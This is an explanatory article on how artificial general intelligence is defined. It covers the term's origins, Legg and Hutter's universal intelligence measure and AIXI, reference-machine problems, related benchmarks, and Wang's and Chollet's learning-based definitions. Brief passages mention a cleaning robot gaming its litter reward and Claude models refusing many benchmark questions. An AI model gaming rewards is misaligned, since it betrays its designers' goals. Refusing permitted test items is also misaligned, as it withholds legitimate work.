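# Defining artificial general intelligence: what "artificial", "general" and "intelligence" mean

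## Where the term came from and what is disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial intelligence that can deal with a wide range of problems, whereas most AI programs handle only the problem, or small family of problems, they were built for. Researchers use the term for a scientific goal, companies for something they hope to sell, and forecasters for an event they try to date. They also define it differently. Some require a machine to do whatever a person can do, others require it to be able to *learn* whatever a person can learn, and a few researchers define AGI without mentioning people. The disagreement is as old as the term, and much of it comes from how the term spread.

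### Gubrud, 1997

The earliest known use of the term seems to be in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to stabilise. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, dates the paper to a Foresight conference on nanotechnology in November of that year. Gubrud used the term for AI that could run a war economy without people. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that an army or a firm could use in essentially any phase of its work that would otherwise need a human mind. They could copy the design of the brain but did not have to, and they did not have to be conscious. Gubrud cared about whether a machine could take a person's place in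 work such as managing a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

The phrase does not seem to have spread from Gubrud's use of it. The people who made it famous came up with it independently a few years later and only afterwards heard about Gubrud.

### From "Real AI" to "AGI"

Around 2001 or 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin began collecting chapters for a book on machines that could think as broadly as people do. They wanted to distinguish this work from most AI research, which they called "narrow AI" in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or algebra. Peter Voss, a software entrepreneur who wrote one of the chapters, later gave the podcast host Morhardt the example of Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer of the 1990s.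 Deep Blue could not play checkers, and Voss thought the intelligence it showed belonged to its engineers.

Wang (2007) writes that AI research began with the goal of building thinking machines but drifted towards special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem had turned out to be so hard. In the same online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence*, which he still updates, he writes that many AGI researchers see AGI as the original AI, with the G added to distinguish it from the special-purpose work that had come to be called AI.

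The book's working title was "Real AI". Goertzel knew that this would annoy people, and he told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the annoyance would have been fair, since narrow AI is real AI too. Another candidate was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil already used for roughly what Goertzel had in mind. But its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly disparaging of Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for something else, as Goertzel explained in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011). He paraphrased John Searle's "strong AI" as the hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it had a mind, we should assume that it has one. Searle himself made the stronger claim that a computer with the right program really is a mind. His hypothesis is about whether machines have minds, and a machine could solve a great many kinds of problem whether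 or not it is true.

So Goertzel emailed friends to ask for a better title. He said in 2011 and again in 2013 that Shane Legg proposed "artificial general intelligence". Legg had worked for Goertzel in the late 1990s and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel was less sure and named "either" Legg or Voss. Voss says the three of them decided on the term together. Pei Wang, another contributor, wanted "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order, but the group did not like how the abbreviation GAI would sound to Americans. Part of the appeal of "AGI" was that psychologists already spoke of general intelligence, or the g factor, which is the common factor they extract from the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests.

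Sources disagree about when the book was published and when the term was coined. Goertzel and Voss both date the book to 2005. The publisher, Springer, lists the hardcover of the volume, edited by Goertzel and Pennachin, under 30 November 2006 and the electronic edition under 17 January 2007, with a copyright date of 2007. Citations dated 2005, 2006 and 2007 therefore refer to the same book. Voss told Morhardt that the term was coined in 2002, but his author biography, The Atlas Society's *Peter Voss*, says 2001. The best evidence here is Voss (2002), a summary of his own chapter that survives in a repost dated 22 August 2002. It uses "artificial general intelligence" and its abbreviation, and gives the forthcoming book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. If the repost's date is right, the term existed by the summer of 2002, though it could have been coined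 in 2001, and the old and new titles were both in use for a while.

Who deserves the credit is harder to say. Goertzel's earlier accounts, which are closer to the event, favour Legg. But he misremembered the date of his own book by a year, and he has placed his first meeting with Gubrud at a 2010 conference in one account and a 2009 conference in another. The emails would settle the question if anyone still has them.

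Voss described general intelligence as the skills, not specific to any domain, that a system needs to acquire knowledge in a wide range of domains, or "the ability to learn anything". Gubrud had also mentioned acquiring knowledge, but he was concerned with what the machine could take over, while Voss was concerned with how it gained its abilities. A machine that was built with every human skill but never learned another would largely meet Gubrud's definition but not Voss's.

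When the AGI community formed, researchers did not have to choose between such readings. Goertzel and the futurist Bruce Klein held a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, which about 40 researchers attended, and annual conferences followed from 2008. Goertzel says many researchers had been hiding their interest in the subject to protect their reputations, and he wanted the meetings open to every approach. That openness was probably good politics, but it also let people with different goals gather under one name, and Wang reports that they reached no consensus on the definition. In their introduction to a later collection on the field's foundations, Wang and Goertzel treated the precise definition of AGI as a question for the field's own theories to work out.

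### A complaint about each word

Goertzel never loved the term. Looking back in the podcast interview, he went through it word by word and concluded that "they're all bad".

- **Artificial:** the word suggests an artifice, a tool that somebody makes for use, whereas the aim is to build agents.
- **General:** no real system will ever be totally general, because a truly general intelligence would need infinite computing power and every physical system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.
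- **Intelligence:** outside abstract mathematics nobody has a clear idea what the word means, and the definition now in fashion, maximising expected future reward, goes wrong in various ways.

He kept the term anyway, because everyone knew what "AI" was and technical people seemed to grasp "AGI" at once. But people who grasp a term at once may each understand it differently. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem an illusion of consensus, in which the familiar term makes researchers seem to share a goal, so nobody argues about what the goal should be.

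Wang argues that researchers all start from human intelligence but copy it at different levels. Some want to reproduce the structure of the brain, and others a person's outward behaviour, the capability to solve hard practical problems, a set of cognitive functions such as memory, reasoning and perception, or a single principle of rationality from which the rest should follow. These are separate engineering projects, and Wang thinks the best way to achieve one is usually a poor way to achieve another. "General" also has several meanings. It can mean that a system solves every problem that humans can solve, solves every problem that a computer could in principle solve, or can at least *try* any problem it can represent. Wang says no AGI researcher has proposed that an AGI would solve all problems whatsoever, though critics often attack that reading.

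### Agents, goals and benchmarks

Much of the argument about intelligence uses a small vocabulary from decision theory and machine learning. An *agent* is a system that acts, and its *environment* is the world it acts on. The two take turns. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action; the environment changes in response and returns a new observation together with a *reward*, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. If the rewards over *n* steps are *r*₁, *r*₂, … *r*ₙ, then the agent's success in that environment is the expected total

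E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ],

where "expected" means the average over whatever chance events occur along the way. For a chess program the environment is the board and the opponent, the actions are the legal moves, and the reward might be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for everything else.

A *goal* is the outcome towards which the agent's actions tend, or the outcome that its designer wants from it. A reward expresses a goal as a numerical score, sometimes inaccurately. If a designer wants a clean room and gives a robot one point for each piece of litter it picks up, the robot can score more by tipping out the bin and starting again than by leaving the room clean. Describing something as an agent with a goal does not imply that it wants anything. An engineer can describe a thermostat this way, with the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees.

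Researchers disagree about whether this picture covers all of intelligence. Marcus Hutter, who built a mathematical theory of ideal agents on it, holds that most if not all known facets of intelligence amount to maximising some utility function, a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes. Goertzel doubts this and points to David Weinbaum's work on "open-ended intelligence", in which a system keeps remaking itself along with its surroundings and need not have one fixed thing to maximise.

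A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so researchers can compare systems on the same tasks. The score measures performance on those tasks, and inferring "understanding" or "intelligence" from it requires an argument. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the benchmarks for "language understanding", where researchers still dispute whether the tests measure understanding. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) thought it fairly easy to name tests for a finished human-level AGI, such as the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in typed conversation, or a robot's graduation from university. He thought measures of partial progress were much more contentious. He was probably too optimistic about the tests for finished AGI. Wang notes that later claims that a program had passed the Turing test helped to reopen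 the argument about what AI is.

### What a definition is for

People who offer a definition of AGI may be doing quite different things, and it pays to ask which.

They may be *reporting usage*, as a dictionary does. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, for example, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI mean either superhuman intelligence or something like consciousness. A survey could check whether such a report is true.

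They may be *stipulating* a meaning, as Gubrud did when he said what he would mean by the phrase. A stipulation can't be false, but it can be useless, or it can mislead readers who still understand the word in its old sense.

They may be giving an *operational definition*, which sets a test or observation for deciding whether the term applies. An example is "A system is an AGI if and only if it graduates from a university." This usefully settles arguments about particular machines, but people will then argue about whether graduating is the right test.

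Or they may be attempting what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called *explication*, which means replacing a loose everyday concept with a more exact one. His standard example is replacing "warm" with temperature. The new concept must be exact, and close enough to the old one to replace it in most contexts. It should also be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state general laws, and as simple as the other requirements allow. Carnap accepted that an explication may sometimes depart from ordinary usage. Zoologists, for example, settled on a concept of fish that excludes whales, and the fact that people once called whales fish doesn't refute it.

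Hutter's theory, like most serious accounts of intelligence, is best read as an attempt at explication, which means replacing a loose concept with an exact one. Such an account may depart from how people ordinarily talk, but it is fair to object that the exact concept has lost what made people care about the loose one, or that nobody can use it.

### Agreeing on everything except the word

Suppose Mara and Tom test the same program for a month and agree on all the results. It drafts contracts, finds faults in code, passes medical examinations and translates between forty languages. It also needed a large part of the internet for its training, and it doesn't retain what users teach it from one day to the next. Mara calls the program an AGI because it handles a wide range of tasks it wasn't specifically designed for. Tom disagrees because he thinks a general intelligence must be able to learn,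 and this program has stopped learning.

Another test won't settle the disagreement between Mara and Tom, because they can already predict equally well what the program will do next. They disagree about which of its features the word "general" should describe, and to resolve that they need to say what they want to use the word for. An employer thinking about replacing staff next month may do well to side with Mara. Tom's question is better for someone who plans to use the machine in situations its training never covered.

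Some disputes about whether AGI has arrived are mostly about what the term means. Musser asked several researchers in September 2026, after OpenAI had suggested that its model Astra might be AGI or close to it. Agüera y Arcas told him that AGI came with the first large language models, even though they were barely articulate, because a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of requests. Joscha Bach, a veteran of the AGI community, answered that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, and would learn much better than people do from far less reading. Agüera y Arcas could accept Bach's point about training data, and Bach could accept that people can ask these models for almost anything, and they could still disagree about whether the models are AGI. Goertzel's view is more mixed. He told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself,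 though faster, and that it still lacks a creative spark. His objection is partly about the word and partly about what the model can do, and more time with the model could prove him wrong on the second point.

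## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

Many people define intelligence in machines as the ability to achieve goals and to keep achieving them when circumstances change. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a formula, which they call *universal intelligence*. It is probably the most exact definition of general intelligence anyone has proposed, and its exactness has allowed researchers to show where it fails.

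### The case for the view

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had already proposed. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, counted some 70 of them. The wordings vary, but nearly all describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Most also imply that the individual can succeed or fail, so it must have a goal. Their emphasis on learning and adapting implies that the individual can't fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter summarized these ideas as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

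Others had defined intelligence in nearly the same way. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes physical abilities such as strength and sharp eyesight. Goertzel defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards), defended McCarthy's definition in a 2020 commentary. In Sutton's view, a system has a goal to the extent that people understand it better through the outcomes it brings about than through its mechanism.

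McCarthy was thinking only of our world. Legg and Hutter's definition covers many environments, so it needs a rule for how much each one counts, and most of the definition's problems come from that rule.

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, include goals because the intelligence of an agent without an objective would have no observable consequences, though they grant that such an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense. Their view takes the goals as given, but some critics think that forming goals is part of intelligence.

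The definition also does not list mental faculties. Reasoning, planning and abstract thought matter because an agent without them would fail in more environments, but a machine might succeed using faculties that people lack. The definition can therefore cover a person, a dog and a program.

Legg and Hutter's definition ignores how the agent works inside, so it is open to an objection from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care, because if a table really let a machine succeed across a huge range of environments, the machine would have the power they set out to define. Their answer is consistent, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks intelligence is about how a system reaches its answers.

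### Building the formula

Call the agent π and the environment μ. Both are rules that start from everything that has happened so far: π gives a probability for each possible action, and μ gives one for each observation and reward. Legg and Hutter use the reward to set the goal because they can't assume that every agent understands language. People train dogs the same way, with treats. (Whether a reward can express every goal is a separate dispute.)

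The value *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on the time scale. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round almost from the start, while another experiments for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time scale by admitting only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. *V* then always lies between 0 and 1, and how each environment distributes its rewards over time determines how much early success counts relative to late success.

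The "wide range of environments" in the definition is the set of all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate. These include environments that involve chance, such as a series of coin tosses. Without this restriction, the range would include environments that have no finite description, most of which would have no pattern for an agent to learn.

There are still infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more, and they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity *K* of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal computer, the *reference machine*, print it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no program much shorter than the digits themselves.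 *K*(μ) applies the same idea to the description of an environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over all the environments μ.

Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments get more weight because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1 to 4, and it gives 58 when *k* is 5. Both rules fit the data, so people must be choosing 10 because its rule is simpler.

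Following Occam's razor can lead to a bad outcome. In another example from Legg and Hutter, a man points to one banknote after another, asks "Yes or no?", and hands over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who had noticed no pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, so their measure has to reward bets that are good on average across many environments.

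*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has force because the formula's weights assume that simple environments are more likely or more important, and nothing in the formula justifies that assumption.

Legg and Hutter check that their formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among many. A simple learner that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than both. A learner that remembers two steps back does better again, and one that also plans two steps ahead does better still. Planning ahead helps in a playground environment, where sliding down earns sixteen times as much reward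 as resting at the bottom, but the agent must first climb for one round without reward. An agent that looks only at the next reward will rest, except when it happens to try something at random.

Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would fall on this scale. Much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might do about as well as people.

### The agent at the top of the scale

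Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. At every step it considers all the computable environments that could have produced its history. It weights each environment by how simple it is and how well it predicted that history, works through every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, places this ideal at the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence that extends well past human-level AGI.

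No computer can run AIXI. To be sure of *K*(μ), someone would have to check every program shorter than the best one found so far. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. A search can therefore keep finding shorter programs but can't always prove that it has found the shortest. Even if all the complexities were known, working through every possible future would take far too long to be practical.

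AIXI's top score also isn't independent evidence that the measure is right. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an agent has the maximum score exactly when it is Bayes-optimal, meaning it chooses as well as possible given its starting probabilities. This is unsurprising, because the score uses the same probabilities as its weights. Hutter conceded in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that there was still no convincing notion of optimality for AIXI.

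### Two agents that change places

A toy example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist earns | Generalist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The specialist's total is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.4875. The generalist's total is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.475. The specialist scores higher, although it does badly in two of the three environments.

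Now choose another reference machine, on which C takes 1 bit to describe and A takes 3. The specialist's total falls to 0.1875 and the generalist's rises to 0.5125. Neither agent has changed. (The real measure covers infinitely many environments. The weights here add up to 0.875 and nobody has normalized them, so the totals are not averages.)

Real programming languages differ in much the same way. Legg and Veness point out that a reference machine resembling Lisp makes environments built from lists short to describe, while one resembling Prolog does the same for environments with logical rules.

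The usual reassurance is the *invariance theorem*. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes *K* by at most a constant number of bits. In the toy example, a constant of 2 is enough. Two bits hardly matter when compressing a large file, but *K* is an exponent in the formula, so a two-bit change multiplies or divides an environment's weight by four. A few bits also make the largest proportional difference to the complexity of the simplest environments, which carry the most weight.

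In pure prediction, evidence eventually outweighs a bad start, and changing the machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. An agent is in a worse position because its own actions determine what evidence it will see.

### Bad priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much harm a bad choice of reference machine can do. They take any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They call this punishment hell. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so the agent starts out nearly certain that departing from the policy leads to hell. They call these starting probabilities a *dogmatic prior*.

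In one version, AIXI assigns about 99% probability to the threatening environment and about 1% to the ordinary mixture. Disobeying can bring reward only if the threat is false, so AIXI expects less than 0.01 reward from it. As long as AIXI expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing, it does nothing. The two environments look identical to an agent that obeys, so AIXI never learns that the threat is empty and continues to assign it about 99% probability.

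An AIXI built on one reference machine can score close to the minimum when measured with another. Conversely, for any computable policy, even "do nothing", there is a reference machine that gives it nearly the top score. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic AIXI can stick to a policy that gets one bit in three right, when tossing a coin would get half. Leike and Hutter, the latter of whom invented AIXI, conclude that it is a relative theory of intelligence.

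The invariance theorem holds in all of these cases, but it doesn't solve the problem. In the version with the 0.01 threshold, the dogmatic machine can simulate the ordinary one using a translation program of at most 7 bits. A translation program in the other direction has to include the policy, but "do nothing" takes few bits to describe.

### Choosing a better machine, or fewer environments

One reply is that nobody would sensibly pick such a machine. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, and they suggested keeping to simple machines. But this requires a way to decide which machines are simple. Markus Müller tried to rank them by how easily they imitate one another, and found that the calculation never settles on a stable answer. Hutter had suggested requiring a short translation to and from some accepted machine, but a 7-bit translation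 is already short, and someone still has to choose the accepted machine.

Legg and Veness also consider the opposite approach, a complicated reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, so that the likely environments resemble the real world. This seems the most sensible choice for anyone who wants to use the measure, but it gives up much of what made the measure universal and brings it close to McCarthy's definition, which refers to a single world.

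Another reply is to restrict the environments. A dogmatic prior works by making the agent expect that a mistake could never be undone. Leike and Hutter point to ergodic Markov decision processes, a class of environments in which the agent can always get back to any situation. If the agent also looks far enough ahead, its results in these environments approach the best possible ones in the long run, even with a bad prior. But people do make mistakes they can't undo, and a definition restricted to these environments ignores the ability to avoid such mistakes, which is part of what intelligence is for.

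The designer can instead make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds deliberate exploration to AIXI's method, and its average performance approaches the best available whichever reference machine is used. To achieve this, it must try actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can even meet this standard by falling into a trap where every action is equally useless, because no action available there would do better.

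### What the computable tests found

Legg and Veness built a practical version of the measure, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth that produces random values. They generate programs at random, treat each as an environment, and average the agent's rewards. Short programs are more likely to come up than long ones, so simple environments get extra weight without anyone having to calculate *K*. They discard programs that run for too long. They also flip the sign of the rewards half the time, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

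Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order they expected. From worst to best, these were a random agent, one that ignores its observations, three variants of a standard learning algorithm called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Changing the number of symbols, or the order in which a program outputs its observation and reward, made no real difference to the results.

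This is only somewhat encouraging. All the variations were small changes to one machine, and Legg and Veness describe their result as a single data point. They also judged the test partly by whether it ranked the agents as they already thought it should.

Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people and a simple Q-learning program in small artificial environments with three, six or nine states, and the people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness, who report this result, suspect that the environments were too random in structure to suit human minds. They may be right, but the result is still awkward, because a definition of intelligence has to stay close to the everyday concept, and most people would not call a program that keeps a table of running averages as intelligent as a person.

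José Hernández-Orallo took a different approach with the C-test, which he began developing with Neus Minaya-Collado in 1998. The person taking it has to give the next letter in a series, such as m after a, d, g, j. The test measures difficulty with Levin's *Kt*, which adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. A computer can calculate *Kt* because a program that runs for too long has a higher total than one already found, so the search can drop it. The test also excludes ambiguous series. After a, b, b, c, c, the next letter could be another c, if each letter appears once more than the one before, or d, if every letter after the first appears twice. Legg and Hutter praised the C-test as a practical test related to their own measure, but complained that the person taking it only observes a series and never has to act.

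The latest version replaces the tiny reference computer with a language model. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, measures the difficulty of a series by how improbable a hint the model needs to continue it correctly, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (chunks of text) the model uses in doing so. A hint's probability is the probability the model assigns to its words. For the series H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, the hint "chemical elements" might be enough. Using a language model deliberately builds in human culture, mostly Western and in English.

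With a small model, Qwen3-14B, as the reference machine, 51 of 151 generated series passed every check. Twelve language models tried them and tended to solve a series less often the harder it was by this measure, with a rank correlation of −0.79, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Ten of the models also appear in Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and their scores on this test and the index had a correlation of 0.76. So the test measures something that other tests also measure, though it covers only series.

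Hernández-Orallo also changed the reference machine. One measure of a model is how difficult the series can become before its fitted success rate drops below two-thirds. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 129 bits, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 119 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 116. With Phi-4, another small model, Fable led with 130, ahead of Opus with 128 and Sol with 125. Chance could easily explain this reversal, because the differences are small, Phi-4 certified only 38 series, and both Claude models had refused so many questions that they ran with a fallback. The two weakest models came last with either machine.

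## Intelligence as learning under limited knowledge and resources

Universal intelligence measures the rewards an agent earns but not what it needed to earn them. AIXI, which has unlimited computing time, gets the highest score, and an agent with the right answers built in would score as well as one that had worked them out. Pei Wang, François Chollet and Michael Timothy Bennett all think this leaves out something essential. They define intelligence by how a system learns or adapts with limited knowledge or resources, though they disagree about how to measure it and what counts as the system.

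### Wang's conditions

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly. It has sufficient resources if it has what it needs to run that procedure, which is mostly time. A van driver with twelve parcels can visit the addresses in about 479 million orders, and a computer can check them all. With sixty parcels, there are too many orders to check. If customers also keep phoning in new addresses while roads close, nobody has a full statement of the problem.

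Wang thinks intelligence applies in cases like that of the sixty parcels. He requires a system to be finite, to work in real time and to be open. A finite system has roughly constant speed and memory, so it has to manage them. Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment, even when the system is busy, and that an answer loses value the later it comes. An open system accepts any task or information that arrives in a form it can take in. It must still do something reasonable when it learns something that contradicts its beliefs or gets a task it has no skill for.

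Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality also starts from the limits on what people know and how long they can think, though "insufficient" is a stronger word than "limited". A system with limited knowledge could cope by accepting only the tasks it can already do, as a pocket calculator does, but Wang's openness condition rules that out.

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean that a system uses its past experience, within its own lifetime, to predict the future and allocate its time and memory. The attempt counts as adaptation even if it fails. A farmer who decides when to sow from thirty years of frost dates has adapted even if a freak June frost destroys the crop, because the decision was reasonable given that record.

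For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers. By this definition, a program that sorts lists perfectly has no intelligence. Fixed abilities are often better to have, because they are simpler and more efficient in surroundings that hardly change. Adapting also doesn't help where everything changes unpredictably, so intelligence is useful between these two extremes.

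### Why unlimited computing power would make intelligence unnecessary

A system with complete knowledge and unlimited time could run the right procedure without ever having to guess or decide what to ignore. AIXI has unlimited computing power but not complete knowledge, since it must still learn which environment it is in. Wang objects that AIXI considers every possibility and picks the best, which people do not usually regard as an intelligent way to solve a problem.

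In 2007, Legg and Hutter argued that resource limits had no place in the definition of intelligence, because people don't normally judge how intelligent something is by the resources it uses. Wang replies that all the intelligence tests he knows of have a time limit, stated or implied.

Neither appeal to usage is decisive, because examiners may set time limits for convenience, and many people would call a machine intelligent if it found cures for diseases by brute force. Wang says only that Legg and Hutter are working on a different problem, not that they are wrong. He wants a definition that helps people design a machine. His own program, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), puts together inference steps as it goes instead of following a fixed procedure for each type of problem. It also divides its time among tasks by priority, so it may handle the same question differently later,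 when its beliefs and workload have changed.

### Objections to Wang

In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, one of the commentaries on Wang's definition published in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) suggested that success at tasks should play a slightly larger part. They argued that this would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. If only the attempt counts, a system that always adjusts sensibly and always fails is still intelligent. Wang accepts this because nobody can guarantee that the future will resemble the past, so requiring success would make intelligence partly a matter of luck. But luck tends to even out over many tasks, and a long run of failures is good evidence that the adjustments weren't sensible, so Wang could probably give success a small role without giving up much.

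In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Stone (2020) wanted a definition that included more. Wang warns against making the definition too broad, because one that covered ordinary software would make AI the same as computer science and give researchers no guidance. This is a reason to limit the definition, but not necessarily to adopt Wang's limit.

Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, complained that Wang had defined "intelligence" and not AI, and had offered only a theory of what intelligence is. Wang had already played down the word "artificial" in his article, saying that little would change if people said "computer intelligence" instead. The objection about theories is more serious, because a theory can be false, while Wang presents a *working definition*, which is a stipulation and so can't be. Yet he seems to want some of the benefits of a theory too, since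 he recommends his definition partly because it explains a lot about how minds work.

Wang also holds that intelligence comes in degrees, but his definition includes no numerical measure for comparing two systems that both adapt. Chollet tried to provide such a measure.

### Chollet: skill and the ability to acquire it

We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and learning it takes a general ability. Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this inference fails for machines, because a developer can produce skill in a machine by writing the knowledge into it or by giving it practically unlimited training data.

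Chollet, then at Google, imagines a program that stores situations from a video game with the right action for each, then looks up the stored situation nearest to the current one. With enough entries it could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling anything unlike its entries. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public getting to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

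Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as its *skill-acquisition efficiency* over some range of tasks. His calculation, like Legg and Hutter's, uses Kolmogorov complexity. Let *S* be the shortest program that does a task well enough, *H*(*S*) its length in bits, and *H*(*S* | *X*) the number of bits that someone who already has *X* still needs. Chollet uses these lengths to define three quantities.

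*Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contains before training:

*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | system at the start)] / *H*(*S*).

Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly affects *P*.

*Experience*, *E*, is the relevant new information that training offers. At each step, Chollet counts the bits by which the new data could reduce what the system still lacks. He adds these up and divides by *H*(*S*). If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first 10 steps of a 100-step course, the other 90 add nothing to its experience, though they would count for a slower learner that needs them.

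*Generalization difficulty*, *GD*, is the share of *S* still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that is perfect on the training examples. Suppose a learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". A very short rule, that any number above zero is true, fits both. Then −0.1 turns out to be true as well. The task required some generalization because the simplest rule that fit the training examples got this new one wrong.

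A task then contributes

value × skill × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

to the system's intelligence, where "value" is how much the evaluator cares about the task. Chollet averages this over the courses of training the system might go through, counting those that fail as zero, and then over the tasks.

### The same score after a thousand times more practice

Suppose two systems, Quick and Slow, learn a card game and end up winning equally often. For simplicity, let value × skill be 1 and *GD* be 0.5 for both. The shortest good strategy takes 1,000 bits, and each system starts with 100 of them, so *P* is 0.1. Every game offers a player 40 relevant bits that it doesn't yet have. Quick absorbs all 40 per game and needs 10 games to learn, while Slow absorbs only 0.04 of a bit per game and needs 10,000.

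| | Games | *P* | *E* | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 0.1 | 10 × 40 / 1,000 = 0.4 | 1 |
| Slow | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 × 40 / 1,000 = 400 | about 0.00125 |

Quick scores 800 times higher than Slow on Chollet's measure, though a benchmark that recorded only wins would rate them equal. The extra games count against Slow only because it was still learning from them. If it had learned as fast as Quick and then played another 9,990 games without learning anything more, it would also score 1. A program with the whole strategy built in would score 0, however well it played, because it would have nothing left to generalize.

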